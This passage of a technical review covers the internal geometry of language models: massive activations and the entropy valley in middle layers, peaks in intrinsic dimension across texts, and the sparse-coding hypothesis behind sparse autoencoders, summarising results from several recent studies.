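Real models behave much like this. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran 7,500 mathematics problems through six models with up to 8 billion parameters. The first token's vector grew in length by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and entropy fell at the same depth. Across the models, layer-to-layer changes in length and entropy had an average correlation of −0.9. In the middle layers of Pythia 410M, the entropy was almost exactly at the limit set by the formula, so the first token's length accounts for nearly all of the valley in that model.

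The LLaMA3 8B ablation, which stopped the first layer's MLP from writing to the first token, gives causal evidence. The first token's vector stayed at most twice as long as the others, and entropy remained at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02. The attention sinks also disappeared. In the normal model, 85% to 100% of heads gave the first token at least 30% of their attention on average, and after the ablation none did.

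The size of the change is hard to judge because Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues give these values in bits but describe related plots as normalized entropy. If the unit is bits, 0.5 corresponds to an effective rank of about 1.4, so the prompt's representations would still be nearly one-dimensional after the ablation. On a normalized scale from 0 to 1, 0.5 would be halfway to the maximum.

A similar intervention also badly damages the model. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, removed the middle layer's PC1 direction from the output of one early MLP in Llama-3.1-8B. The model's loss rose from 2.60 to 10.91 nats, close to the loss from random guessing among its roughly 128,000 tokens. Restoring the PC1 component at the middle layer barely helped, presumably because the layers in between had already run without it. These ablations identify the cause of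 the valley, but they do not show what the middle layers of a working model would look like without the valley.

The mechanism also differs between models. Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build up their massive activations in more than one stage, and the valley disappears completely only when every stage is removed. In Gemma 7B, all the vectors start out long, and the model shortens every vector except the first token's. In some models, attention sinks remained after the ablation removed the valley.

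### The rest of the prompt

Delisle and Tan studied whether the other tokens are compressed too, using the middle layer of several models and about 10,000 tokens from 128 passages of Wikipedia text. They centred the vectors and computed PC1's share of the variance, first for all tokens and then without the first position or any special tokens, such as the marker that some models place at the start of a text.

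| Model | PC1 share, all tokens | Without first position and special tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start marker | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 14.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, no start marker | 8.8% | 8.7% |

In GPT-2 and in Llama-3.1-8B with its usual start marker, no single direction dominates once first tokens are excluded. First tokens made up 1.3% of the Llama sample but accounted for nearly all of PC1's share of the variance. Among the remaining vectors, the largest share for any direction was 2.9%, so their participation ratio must be at least 35.

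In Qwen-2.5-7B, removing the first position changes almost nothing. The model could be compressing ordinary tokens too, but massive activations on other tokens could have the same effect, since Sun and colleagues found them on punctuation and short words in several models. Llama-3.1-8B shows a similar result without a start marker, as its PC1 keeps 91.3% of the variance even after removing the first position.

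Excluding tokens by vector length rather than position helps separate the two explanations. In a related model, Qwen3-8B-Base, Delisle and Tan excluded every vector more than five times as long as the median. At layer 7 this removed 0.8% of tokens, about one per 128-token passage, and PC1's share fell from 99.7% to 2.9%. Cutoffs of 10 and 20 times the median gave the same result, so the long vectors are clearly separate from the rest. At layer 18 of 36, the share fell from 99.1% to 2.5%. Qwen-2.5-7B is a different model, but given these results, the most likely explanation for its 99.7% is a few long vectors elsewhere in the text.

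PC1's share also depends on passage length. Delisle and Tan measured layer 6 of Pythia-160M on 100,000 tokens at a time, divided into passages of different lengths. PC1's share was 87.6% with 128-token passages, 66.6% with 512 tokens, and 33.0% with 2,049 tokens. The ratio of PC1's variance to all other variance was about 7.1, 2.0 and 0.5, respectively. Making the passages four times longer divided the ratio by roughly four, as expected if each passage contains a fixed number of very long vectors however many tokens it has. A study that uses short passages will therefore find a stronger "bottleneck" in the same model.

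Little of this compression may reach attention and the MLP, because a normalization step first rescales each token's vector to a similar length. In the example with 100 perpendicular vectors, dividing each vector by its own length would bring the entropy back up from 0.10 to 4.6 nats. Skean and colleagues measured entropy at several points inside each layer and found only mild compression in the normalized input to attention and in the outputs of attention and the MLP. The large drop appeared after the model had added those outputs back to the stream. They interpret this as the stream filtering information, but the same pattern would appear if the stream contained one very long vector and attention and the MLP normalized their inputs. At the end of Pythia-160M, the final normalization reduced PC1's share from 64% to 6%.

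PC1 also contains little information about the text. Delisle and Tan used linear regression to predict how uncertain Qwen-2.5-7B was about the next token. A regression on PC1 alone explained 4% of the variation, while one on the rest of the vector explained 68%. For the current token's frequency in the training text, the figures were 0% and 92%.

A model can depend on PC1 without depending on how its values differ between texts. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing each token's value along PC1 with the overall average raised the loss from 2.60 to 4.61 nats, but replacing it with the average for that position in the passage left the loss at 2.60. The model depends on a large value at the first token, but that value can be the same for every text. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the second replacement still raised the loss, from 2.58 to 4.44. This is consistent with massive activations on tokens such as punctuation,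 whose positions vary from text to text.

*Capacity without Access*, a study of how hidden vectors vary across depth, also gives direct evidence against a general loss of information. It reports that vectors in the middle layers keep a broad range of directions and a varied spectrum, but have only a small component in the directions that determine the model's output. On this account, the middle layers hold plenty of information that the output step cannot yet use.

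### Whether compression helps the model

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues accept that massive activations cause the valley and argue that they organize the model's computation. Their account, Mix-Compress-Refine, divides a model into three phases:

- **Mix**, the first 20% of layers at most: attention spreads widely, and tokens gather information from their context.
- **Compress**, from about 20% to 85% of the depth: massive activations appear, attention shifts to the sink, and tokens exchange much less information.
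- **Refine**, the last 15%: the other tokens' vectors grow until they are closer in length to the first one, entropy rises, and many heads attend to specific positions, such as the previous token.

The second phase plausibly serves to keep tokens distinct. If every layer kept averaging information across tokens, their vectors might become too similar to tell apart, and sinks would limit this. This doesn't require the content of the other tokens to become low-dimensional, and sinks should help preserve the differences between those tokens.

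For evidence that compression helps, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the vectors at each layer and found that accuracy was highest between 25% and 75% of the depth. They also repeated the embedding tests from *Layer by Layer* on larger models, where these layers beat early and late ones by 10% to 20%. But when they applied the model's output step to intermediate layers, next-token predictions kept improving up to the last layer. This fits their idea that embeddings benefit from compression, while generating text also needs the refinement phase.

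Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, reached a different conclusion about the most compressed layers. They tested whether Llama 3.2 models, Gemma 3 models and models trained specifically to produce embeddings placed a sentence closer to its paraphrase than to a distractor that shared many of its words but meant something else. For example, "the dog chased the cat" should be closer to "the cat fled from the dog" than to "the cat chased the dog". With vectors averaged over the tokens, the models often did worse in the middle layers and recovered in later ones.

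Standard embedding tasks gave similar results. Scores for classification, retrieval and sentence similarity rose through the early layers, fell at about 40% to 60% of the depth, and usually peaked in the last few layers, though not always in the final one. This dip occurred where entropy reached its minimum and began to rise again. But reranking scores hardly changed with depth, and clustering scores generally improved.

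These results partly conflict with the earlier ones, and differences in models and tasks may explain some of the disagreement. A broad peak between 25% and 75% of the depth could also hide a dip in the centre. But the results make it hard to argue that embeddings are best where entropy is lowest. One model that Rizwan and colleagues tested attends to the whole text at once and has roughly constant entropy across its layers. Its embedding scores also dip in the middle, so low entropy is not necessary for the dip.

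Massive activations might cause part of the dip. An average over all tokens includes the first token's very long vector, which could obscure the differences between texts. This would fit the finding that embeddings taken from the last token alone typically levelled off or improved slowly over the same layers instead of dipping. Rizwan and colleagues do not test this explanation, but repeating their measurements without the long vectors would test it.

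Researchers also debate whether massive activations are necessary. Sun and colleagues trained models with an extra learned key and value in attention, where heads could put unused attention weight, and these models did not develop massive activations. This suggests that a model needs some way for a head to do nothing, and that a very long token vector is only one way to provide it.

Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, argues that massive activations are functional. He tested whether they arise because a single stream has to hold both intermediate work and the final answer. His models had two streams. Layers could erase and rewrite the first but could only add to the second, which the model used to make its prediction. In the 290-million-parameter version, the largest coordinate of the second stream was about 3.4 times as large on the first token as on the average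 token. Training the model to write to this stream less often increased this ratio to 4.7.

The comparison with the standard model weakens this argument. The standard model's figure was 1.01, so its largest coordinate was no larger on the first token than elsewhere. This pattern resembles an outlier dimension more than the massive activations of larger models. Another version, with normalization added inside attention, had a figure of only 0.13. All the versions predicted text about equally well, so a concentration on the first token does not seem necessary at this scale.

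Reducing the influence of a massive activation can also slightly improve performance. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, Shi and colleagues masked some of the coordinates through which the massive activation affects attention, which weakened the attention sinks without removing them. Scores on five benchmarks rose by 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points without further training. These gains are small, but they don't suggest that the model benefits from the first token's direction being as dominant as ordinary training makes it.

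### Low rank is not a sparse code

Rotating a set of sparse vectors can remove all their zeros without changing their entropy, so low entropy would not establish sparsity even if it described every token. The massive vector has almost all its energy in a few coordinates, but these are the same for every text. In LLaMA2-7B, coordinates 1415 and 2533 take nearly the same values whether the prompt is about chemistry or football, so they cannot encode the difference.

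## The case that the middle layers are high-dimensional

Some researchers conclude the opposite, that representations expand in the middle layers. At each layer, they take one vector from each of thousands of texts and estimate the set's intrinsic dimension, which is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point in it. The estimate typically rises through the early layers, peaks before or around the middle, and then falls.

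An early version of this result came from transformers trained on protein sequences and images rather than language. In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) averaged each input's token vectors into one vector and used TwoNN to estimate the intrinsic dimension of the averaged vectors at each layer. In three protein models, the dimension rose to about 20, 25 and 32 within the first third of the layers, with higher peaks in larger models. It then fell to between 5 and 7 and stayed there for more than half of the depth. In the image models, it peaked at about 25 to 32 and fell to only about 22. Before training, the dimension was flat across the layers of the largest image model, so the architecture alone does not produce the peak.

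### The peak in language models

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, looked for the same pattern in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-7B, OPT-6.7B and Pythia-6.9B. All five have 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. The procedure was as follows:

1. Cut 50,000 passages of 20 words and punctuation marks from each of three text collections: novels, Wikipedia articles, and the Pile, a mixture of web pages, books, code and other sources.
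2. Run each passage through the model and store the last token's stream vector after every layer. Only the last token can draw on the whole passage.
3. Divide the vectors into groups of 10,000 and estimate each group's dimension with GRIDE, which compares the distances to the $k$-th and $2k$-th neighbours.
4. Choose a $k$ at which the estimate is stable, usually around 32.

In four of the models, the dimension began to climb steeply at about layer 6 or 7, and the peak was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, the peak lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five models had a second peak near the end, which was lower than the first except in OLMo. Halving or doubling $k$ barely changed the curves. Passages of 128 tokens gave very similar results in the two models where the researchers tried them.

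They then shuffled the words of each collection and cut new passages from the result. This keeps each word's frequency but destroys grammar and meaning. The dimension stayed low at every layer. The peak therefore depends on something the model computes from coherent text, and not simply on variety in the input, because shuffled text allows more word combinations than real text does.

The peak also developed during Pythia's training, as Cheng and Antonello found too. Cheng and colleagues say that untrained models have no peak, but the earliest checkpoint they list is from step 512 of 143,000, so their result is about a barely trained model. The flat curve of the untrained image model does support their claim, though.

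### What changes at the peak

To find out what the model does in these layers, Cheng and colleagues trained small classifiers on each layer's vectors. Two tasks tested surface features, with the classifier predicting a sentence's length or which of 1,000 words it contained. Three others tested grammar and meaning, with the classifier detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, two clauses were in the wrong order, or a random word had replaced a noun or verb.

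Accuracy on the surface tasks fell as the dimension rose. On the other three tasks, accuracy generally reached or neared its maximum in the layers where dimension peaked. The accuracy of classifiers for film-review sentiment and toxic comments levelled off in the same layers. In OPT, where dimension peaks late, accuracy on grammar and meaning also peaked late, so the match is not just due to both occurring at a typical depth.

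However, accuracy on grammar and meaning mostly stayed high after the peak, while the dimension fell, so a layer can hold this information without having a high dimension. The peak may mark the layers that compute the information, which later layers then keep in fewer dimensions.

A comparison of neighbours between layers supports the idea of a change in function. For each passage $i$, find its nearest neighbour in layer A and let $r_i$ be that neighbour's rank by distance from $i$ in layer B. With $N$ passages, the information imbalance is

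$$\Delta(A \to B) = \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i$$

The imbalance from representation A to representation B is near 0 if the nearest neighbours in A are also nearest in B, and near 1 if they are no closer in B than random passages. With 10,000 passages, an imbalance of 0.1 means that a passage's nearest neighbour in A is, on average, its 500th nearest in B. The imbalance from the peak layers to the input layer was high, so passages that were close together at the peak were often far apart at the input. The imbalance between the peak layers of different models was low, so these models arrange passages in similar ways despite differing in architecture and training data.

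Valeriani and colleagues instead found that, in their protein and image models, categories such as the object in a picture were easiest to recover after the peak, once the dimension had fallen. Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. Valeriani and colleagues averaged over tokens and counted how many of an input's nearest neighbours belonged to its category. This test requires members of a category to be closer to one another than to anything else. A trained classifier only needs a boundary between categories, which can exist well before they form tight clusters.

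Cheng and colleagues also asked whether better language models have more pronounced peaks. Across 15 combinations of model and text collection, models whose peak started earlier tended to predict the next token better (the rank correlation between the peak's starting layer and prediction error was 0.65). Higher peaks also tended to go with lower error, but that correlation, −0.46, could be chance (p = 0.09). The 15 points came from only five models, and OPT was the only one with a late peak, so it may account for much of the first correlation.

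### Later measurements

Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, repeated the basic experiment with six models of 7 to 14 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, OLMo, Pythia and Qwen families. They used 100-word passages from Wikipedia, five groups of 10,000 last-token vectors, and TwoNN instead of GRIDE. Intrinsic dimension peaked in the middle layers of all six models. Accuracy on the three tests of grammar and meaning again tended to be highest there, although the researchers call these results "somewhat noisy". The two studies share authors and parts of their method, so they are not fully independent.

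The main experiment compared sentences that differ only in structure. One set joins four clauses with "and", as in "the blacksmith is babbling and the politicians are doubting". The other replaces "and" with "that", which nests each clause inside the one before. The same words vary in both sets, yet representations of the nested sentences had a higher intrinsic dimension in all six models, with the difference typically starting just before the peak in dimension or within it. Intrinsic dimension therefore depends on the structure the model builds from the words as well as on how many of them vary.

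Baroni and colleagues then removed one layer at a time and checked whether the model still predicted the same next token. In four of the six models, removing a layer within the peak disrupted predictions for nested sentences especially often. This is some causal evidence that the peak layers process structure, but it doesn't show that the high dimension itself matters, because removing a layer removes everything that layer does.

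*Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025), a larger survey, found a less consistent pattern in the residual stream. It tested 28 open models, mostly on multiple-choice questions, using TwoNN, GRIDE and a related maximum-likelihood method. The dimension of the MLP outputs, measured before the model adds them to the stream, clearly rose and then fell across the layers. The dimension of the stream itself changed more smoothly, often in only one direction. On simple arithmetic problems, the stream's dimension dipped in the larger Pythia models, and the correct answer began to emerge just after the dip.

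The type of prompt might explain why the stream had no clear peak. A passage cut from Wikipedia can end on any word and continue in many ways, while a multiple-choice prompt always ends where the model has to choose a letter. If this is the reason, the peak in the stream appears when a model reads varied text and may not appear on a narrow task.

A study of brain activity gives the peak some indirect support. In *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026) ran 5,436 picture captions through two text-embedding models and used the vectors to predict brain scans of people looking at the pictures. In both models, the best predictions came from just after the last high-dimensional phase. But the dataset has six captions for each of 906 pictures, so a caption's closest neighbours may often describe the same picture.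 The estimated dimension would then partly reflect differences in wording.

### How high the peak is

"High-dimensional" here means high compared with other layers. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) estimates the dimension of layers in six smaller models, using TwoNN and a maximum-likelihood estimator (MLE). The estimates use about 1,800 vectors per layer, taken from every token position in Wikipedia passages.

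| Model | Stream width | Peak, TwoNN | Share of width | Peak, MLE | Last layer, MLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 768 | 19.2 | 2.5% | 23.1 | 11.2 |
| OPT-125M | 768 | 19.5 | 2.5% | 25.0 | 15.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 21.7 | 2.8% | 27.0 | 17.4 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 1,600 | 20.2 | 1.3% | 27.0 | 14.7 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 20.9 | 1.0% | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 22.1 | 1.1% | 29.8 | 14.1 |

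At its peak, the intrinsic dimension is about 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as in the last layer, but TwoNN never puts it above 3% of the residual stream's width. Other studies give similar magnitudes. Joshi and colleagues report that most of their estimates lie between 5 and 37, for widths of 768 to 4,096. It is therefore fair to describe the middle layers as high-dimensional compared with the last layer, and also to say that language models represent text in few dimensions compared with their width.

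Width has little influence on the peak intrinsic dimension. In Mabrok's data, the residual stream becomes almost three times as wide, but the TwoNN peak stays between 19 and 22. In the Pythia family, Cheng and colleagues found that the peak increased clearly from 2.8 to 6.9 billion parameters and much less from 6.9 to 12 billion.

A layer's intrinsic dimension also depends on the texts used to measure it, so no layer has a single value. Baroni and colleagues measured higher dimensions for sentences with four clauses than for those with two, and the highest for the 100-word passages.

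### The same layers can have low entropy

The peak in intrinsic dimension across texts overlaps with the entropy valley, where the matrix-based entropy of a single prompt drops. In most models that Cheng and colleagues tested, the peak lasts from about 20% to just over 60% of the depth. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues placed their compression phase at about 20% to 85%. Both groups studied Llama 3 8B, where a prompt's entropy falls to about 0.02 while the intrinsic dimension across texts is rising or near its maximum.

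These results are compatible because they describe different sets of vectors. The entropy of a prompt is computed from all the tokens within one text, including the first token, whose vector can be thousands of times longer than the others. The intrinsic dimension is computed from only the last tokens of thousands of texts, which excludes the first tokens.

The first token alone can bring a prompt's effective rank close to 1, but that rank doesn't measure how the last token's vector varies from one prompt to the next. The vector could vary in 20 directions or in 500, and each prompt's effective rank would be the same.

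A single very long vector can determine the entropy, whereas TwoNN depends only on the distances between close neighbours. Even if a sample includes first tokens, their long vectors form a small cluster far from the other points and hardly affect the TwoNN estimate for those points.

Delisle and Tan found that one direction in GPT-2's middle layer carried 96.7% of the variance when first tokens were included. Mabrok's sample also included every token position, and TwoNN still gave a peak dimension of about 19 for the smallest GPT-2. A measure based on variance would give such a set a dimension close to one, even though most of its points differ from their neighbours in many directions.

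Linear measures sometimes agree with intrinsic dimension. In Cheng and Antonello's comparison with brain scans, the 99% variance cutoff did almost as well as GRIDE, and only the participation ratio, which mostly reflects the strongest directions, did not. The conflict therefore seems to come mainly from a few dominant directions and less from the difference between straight and curved sets. Joshi and colleagues still regard the relationship between intrinsic dimension and entropy as an open question. Computing both from the same vectors, with and without the very long ones, would directly test whether dominant directions explain the conflict.

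### From dimension to active features

Intrinsic dimension is also related to the number of features active at once in a sparse code. A vector with $k$ active features is a weighted sum of $k$ directions. If the directions are linearly independent and every weight can change freely, the local dimension is exactly $k$, however many other features the dictionary contains. In this simple model, an intrinsic dimension of about 20 would mean that about 20 features are active for each token.

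Researchers often allow a sparse autoencoder 64 active directions per vector, about three times the estimated dimension. They choose this number rather than measure it from the model, and the estimated dimension can differ from the number of active features for several reasons. The comparison is therefore too weak to show that the autoencoder uses too many directions or splits each real feature into three.

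Features do not vary freely, for one thing. If a text is about Texas, features for Texas, for US states and for place names may all be active and may strengthen or weaken together. If all $k$ weights depend on only $m$ underlying quantities $z$, then

$$x = F\,\alpha(z), \qquad \text{local dimension} \leq \min(k, m)$$

where $F$ is the matrix of active feature directions and $\alpha(z)$ is the list of their weights. With 64 active features that depend on 20 quantities, the local dimension is at most 20, and the autoencoder is right to use 64. A feature that is either off or on at a fixed strength adds no local dimension at all, since its weight cannot change by a small amount.

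The estimators also read low when the true dimension is high, because nearby points become too rare. Take $N$ points spread evenly through a ball of radius $R$ in $d$ dimensions. The share of points within a distance $r$ of the centre is $(r/R)^d$, so one expects the nearest point where this share equals $1/N$:

$$\frac{r}{R} = N^{-1/d}$$

With 10,000 points, the distance from a point at the centre to its nearest neighbour is 0.01 of the radius in two dimensions, 0.63 in 20 and 0.87 in 64. TwoNN assumes that the density is roughly constant over this distance, which is not plausible in 64 dimensions because the distance reaches almost to the edge of the set. Bringing the nearest neighbour within half the radius would take $2^d$ points, about a million in 20 dimensions and about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ in 64.

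A Gaussian cloud shows roughly how large the error can be. For 10,000 points with equal variance in each of 20 dimensions, the number of points within a given distance of a typical point grows as roughly the 18th power of that distance, when measured near its closest neighbours. TwoNN would therefore estimate about 18 dimensions. For 64 dimensions, it would estimate only about 40. This bias is large, but in this ideal case it would not reduce an estimate from 64 to 20. An estimate of 20 is therefore some evidence against 64 features that all vary independently and by similar amounts. If a few features varied much more than the others, the estimate would be lower, because the distances between neighbours would mostly reflect those few.

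Real data also show signs of this dependence on sample size. Baroni and colleagues found that longer texts tended to have higher estimated dimensions. In one comparison, however, they had only 2,176 sentences per group instead of 10,000, and the estimate was no higher than for a set of shorter sentences. They suggest that the smaller sample is the likely reason.

The estimate can also be higher than the number of features active at once, because when the dictionary is large, a vector's nearest neighbours mostly have somewhat different active features. An estimate of 20 is therefore not a strict lower bound on that number, though it may be a lower bound on the dimension of the whole set.

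One could separate these effects by shuffling each autoencoder feature's nonzero weights among the texts where it is active, then rebuilding the vectors and estimating their dimension again. Each text would keep the same active features, but their strengths would no longer depend on each other. If the new estimate were well above the one for the unshuffled reconstructions, dependence between features would explain at least part of the gap between 20 and 64.

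## The case for a sparse code over learned features

Researchers who limit an autoencoder to 64 active directions per vector assume that the residual stream is a sparse code over a very large dictionary of feature directions. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of the token "Canada", whose vector might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". The sum looks dense in the stream's own coordinates, but four numbers are enough to describe it in a dictionary that contains those directions.

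Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, write the hypothesis as an equation that holds for every input:

$$x = Az$$

The columns of $A$ are the $m$ feature directions, and $z$ holds their nonnegative strengths, at most $k$ of which are nonzero. Peng and colleagues also require that $z$ be recoverable from the model's vector $x$ alone.

### When recovery is possible

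If two different codes, each with at most $k$ active features, give the same vector, then their difference has at most $2k$ nonzero entries and $A$ maps it to zero. The code is therefore unique as long as no combination of $2k$ or fewer directions cancels out. To keep small errors small, Peng and colleagues require the slightly stronger condition that no such combination comes close to cancelling.

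Compressed sensing gives the number of dimensions, $d$, that this takes. According to Klindt and colleagues, recovery succeeds with high probability if

$$d > C\,k \log\frac{m}{k}$$

for some constant $C$. With a million features and $C = 1$, 64 active features need about 620 dimensions, and 1,000 active features need about 6,900, more than the 4,096 that Llama 3.1 8B has. Adding features to the dictionary costs little, because $m$ appears only inside the logarithm. Ten million features with 64 active would need about 770 dimensions.

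This guarantee is for methods that search for the best code. The next layer of a transformer has to read features with a matrix multiplication, which is less powerful, and *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) derives the size of the gap. The layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the vector with the feature's direction. If the feature is active with strength 1, it contributes 1. Every other active feature contributes its overlap with that direction, which for random directions is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$, with either sign. This interference from $k$ active features adds noise of about $\sqrt{k/d}$.

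Take 2,304 dimensions, the width of the open model Gemma 2 2B, and a dictionary of 32,768 random directions. If one counts a feature as active when its reading is above 0.5, the number of false positives rises steeply with $k$:

| Active features | Typical interference | Inactive features that read above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.12 | fewer than 1 |
| 64 | 0.17 | about 44 |
| 200 | 0.29 | about 1,460 |

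These numbers only illustrate how the failure happens, because a model can arrange its directions better than at random. Vompa (2026) proves in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* that on the order of $k \log m$ dimensions are enough to read the features of a typical input linearly. A guarantee for every input needs a number of dimensions that grows with $k^2$, because in the worst case all the overlaps have the same sign. If each overlap is 0.1, five active features can then produce an error of 0.5, whereas with random signs it would typically take 25.

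### Inside a sparse autoencoder

In a language model, nobody knows $A$ in advance, so one has to learn the dictionary and the codes together. Olshausen and Field's algorithm searches for the best weights for each input separately, which is slow for billions of vectors. A sparse autoencoder replaces the search with a single matrix multiplication. The TopK version, which Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, use, works as follows:

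1. **Encode:** subtract a learned offset $b$ from the vector and multiply by a matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$. This gives one score for each direction in the dictionary.
2. **Select:** keep the $k$ largest scores and set the others to zero. A ReLU removes any negative score that is left.
3. **Decode:** multiply the remaining scores by the dictionary directions, add them up, and add back the offset.
4. **Compute the loss:** measure how far the result is from the original vector, as a share of the variance.
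5. **Update:** adjust both matrices and the offset slightly to reduce the loss, and repeat with new vectors.

In symbols,

$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b))\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b, \qquad \text{loss} = \frac{\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\text{Var}(x)}$$

The entries of $z$ are called latents to distinguish them from the model's own features, which they may not match. A latent that is never among the $k$ largest gets no training signal and stays unused. Lawson and colleagues count a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without activity. They add a small second term to the loss to train dead latents to reconstruct what the others missed.

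The older alternative to TopK is an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute values of the latents to the loss, as in one version of Olshausen and Field's algorithm. This lets the number of active latents vary between tokens, but it shrinks every active latent below the strength of its feature, as *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) explains. For a single feature of strength 2 and a penalty weight $\lambda$ of 0.4, the loss $(2-z)^2 + 0.4z$ is lowest when the latent $z$ is 1.8. With the same penalty, the latent for a feature of strength below 0.2 is set to zero. TopK has no such bias, but it gives a full stop and a technical term the same number of latents. Two newer designs avoid both problems. BatchTopK keeps the largest scores across a whole batch of tokens, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and leaves scores above it unchanged.

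### Three directions in two dimensions

A small example shows both recovery and its failure. Take three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad d_2 = (-0.5,\,0.866), \qquad d_3 = (-0.5,\,-0.866)$$

Let the encoder score each direction by its dot product with the input, without an offset.

If only $d_1$ is active, with strength 2, the vector is (2, 0) and the scores are 2, −1 and −1. With $k = 1$, the autoencoder keeps only the score of 2 and rebuilds the vector exactly. Three features fit into two dimensions without error because only one is active at a time.

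When two features are active, $d_1$ with strength 2 and $d_2$ with strength 1, the vector is (1.5, 0.866) and the scores are 1.5, 0 and −1.5. Even with $k = 2$, the autoencoder misses the second feature, rebuilds the vector as (1.5, 0), and leaves a quarter of its squared length unexplained. A search would find the right strengths, because 2 and 1 are the only positive weights on two of the directions that give this vector. But the correct strength of $d_1$ is $x_1 + |x_2|/\sqrt{3}$ whenever it is active, and one linear read cannot compute the absolute value. Klindt and colleagues cite a proof that autoencoders with such simple encoders fall short of the best possible recovery, and experiments in which a larger encoder recovered more.

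When all three features are active with strength 1, they add up to (0, 0), the same vector as when no feature is active. Strengths of 3, 2 and 1 likewise give the same vector as 2, 1 and 0, so no method can tell the codes in either pair apart.

### What dictionaries contain

Researchers tried sparse coding on language before the current autoencoders. Klindt and colleagues describe a 2015 test on word vectors in which people looked for the word that did not belong in a group. People found it 57% of the time when the groups came from the original coordinates and 71% when they came from a sparse code. In 2021 Yun and colleagues learned a single dictionary for all layers of BERT and found directions for word meanings and repeated patterns. Researchers then trained autoencoders on a small transformer in 2023 and on large models in 2024. Most of this evidence is qualitative, because researchers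 read the texts that activated a latent most strongly and judged what those texts had in common.

Autoencoders trained on middle layers find latents that people can describe, and *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) notes that middle-to-late layers tend to give the most informative ones. But a description can overstate what a latent detects. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined the top-ranked candidates for reasoning features in several models. Depending on the model, layer and texts, 30% to 78% of these latents had most of their activity on a small set of tokens. A latent that seems to detect careful reasoning may respond mainly to words such as "however". Concentration was lowest at layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B, halfway through the model.

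*The Tell-Tale Norm* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared answers with and without written-out reasoning in Qwen3 models. The five latents per layer that differed most were much stronger in the last quarter of the layers than in the middle. This result is about the strength of latents, not the number active. It may also reflect longer vectors, because doubling a vector's length roughly doubles the strength of its latents, and residual stream vectors grew in the same layers.

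The largest open collection of these dictionaries, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), is more recent than most of these studies. It provides JumpReLU autoencoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, so a lack of dictionaries is no longer the practical obstacle to studying middle layers.

Peng and colleagues provide the clearest recent attempt to make the hypothesis testable. They prove that if a sparse dictionary describes all vectors exactly, and the inputs cover enough combinations of features, then any smaller dictionary that also describes them exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many active features. They also prove that a dictionary too small to hold every feature should still recover the most common ones. If $p_i$ is the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active, and features are in order of frequency,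 a dictionary of $n$ directions recovers feature $i$ when

$$p_i \geq C \sum_{j>n} p_j$$

A small dictionary's features should therefore reappear in every larger one. Peng and colleagues trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn each text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 had a close match in each of the five larger dictionaries. When the training texts differed, 26% to 59% of directions still matched, compared with at most 15% for principal components. These results give the hypothesis some support, although autoencoders that differ only in their random starting point also learn partly different features. The results also don't directly concern the middle layers of a model that generates text, because the autoencoders were trained on the embedding models' final vectors.

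Larger dictionaries also separated meanings that smaller ones combined. One latent in the 4,096-latent dictionary responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films. The largest dictionary had a separate latent for each.

### One dictionary for every layer

A separate dictionary for each layer makes it hard to follow a feature through the model. Lawson and colleagues therefore trained one autoencoder on the residual stream vectors from all layers, with $k = 32$ active latents at each layer. They expected a latent to become active at some layer and stay active in later ones, since the residual stream carries earlier outputs forward.

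A latent was often active at only one layer for a given token, but the layer varied between tokens, so it might be layer 5 for one token and layer 9 for another. Treating each latent's activity as a distribution over layers gives a variance that measures this spread. Pooled over many tokens, a single latent's variance was 54% to 88% of the variance for all latents together, so latents were not tied to particular layers. For a single token, the variance was only about 1% to 10% of the latent's pooled variance.

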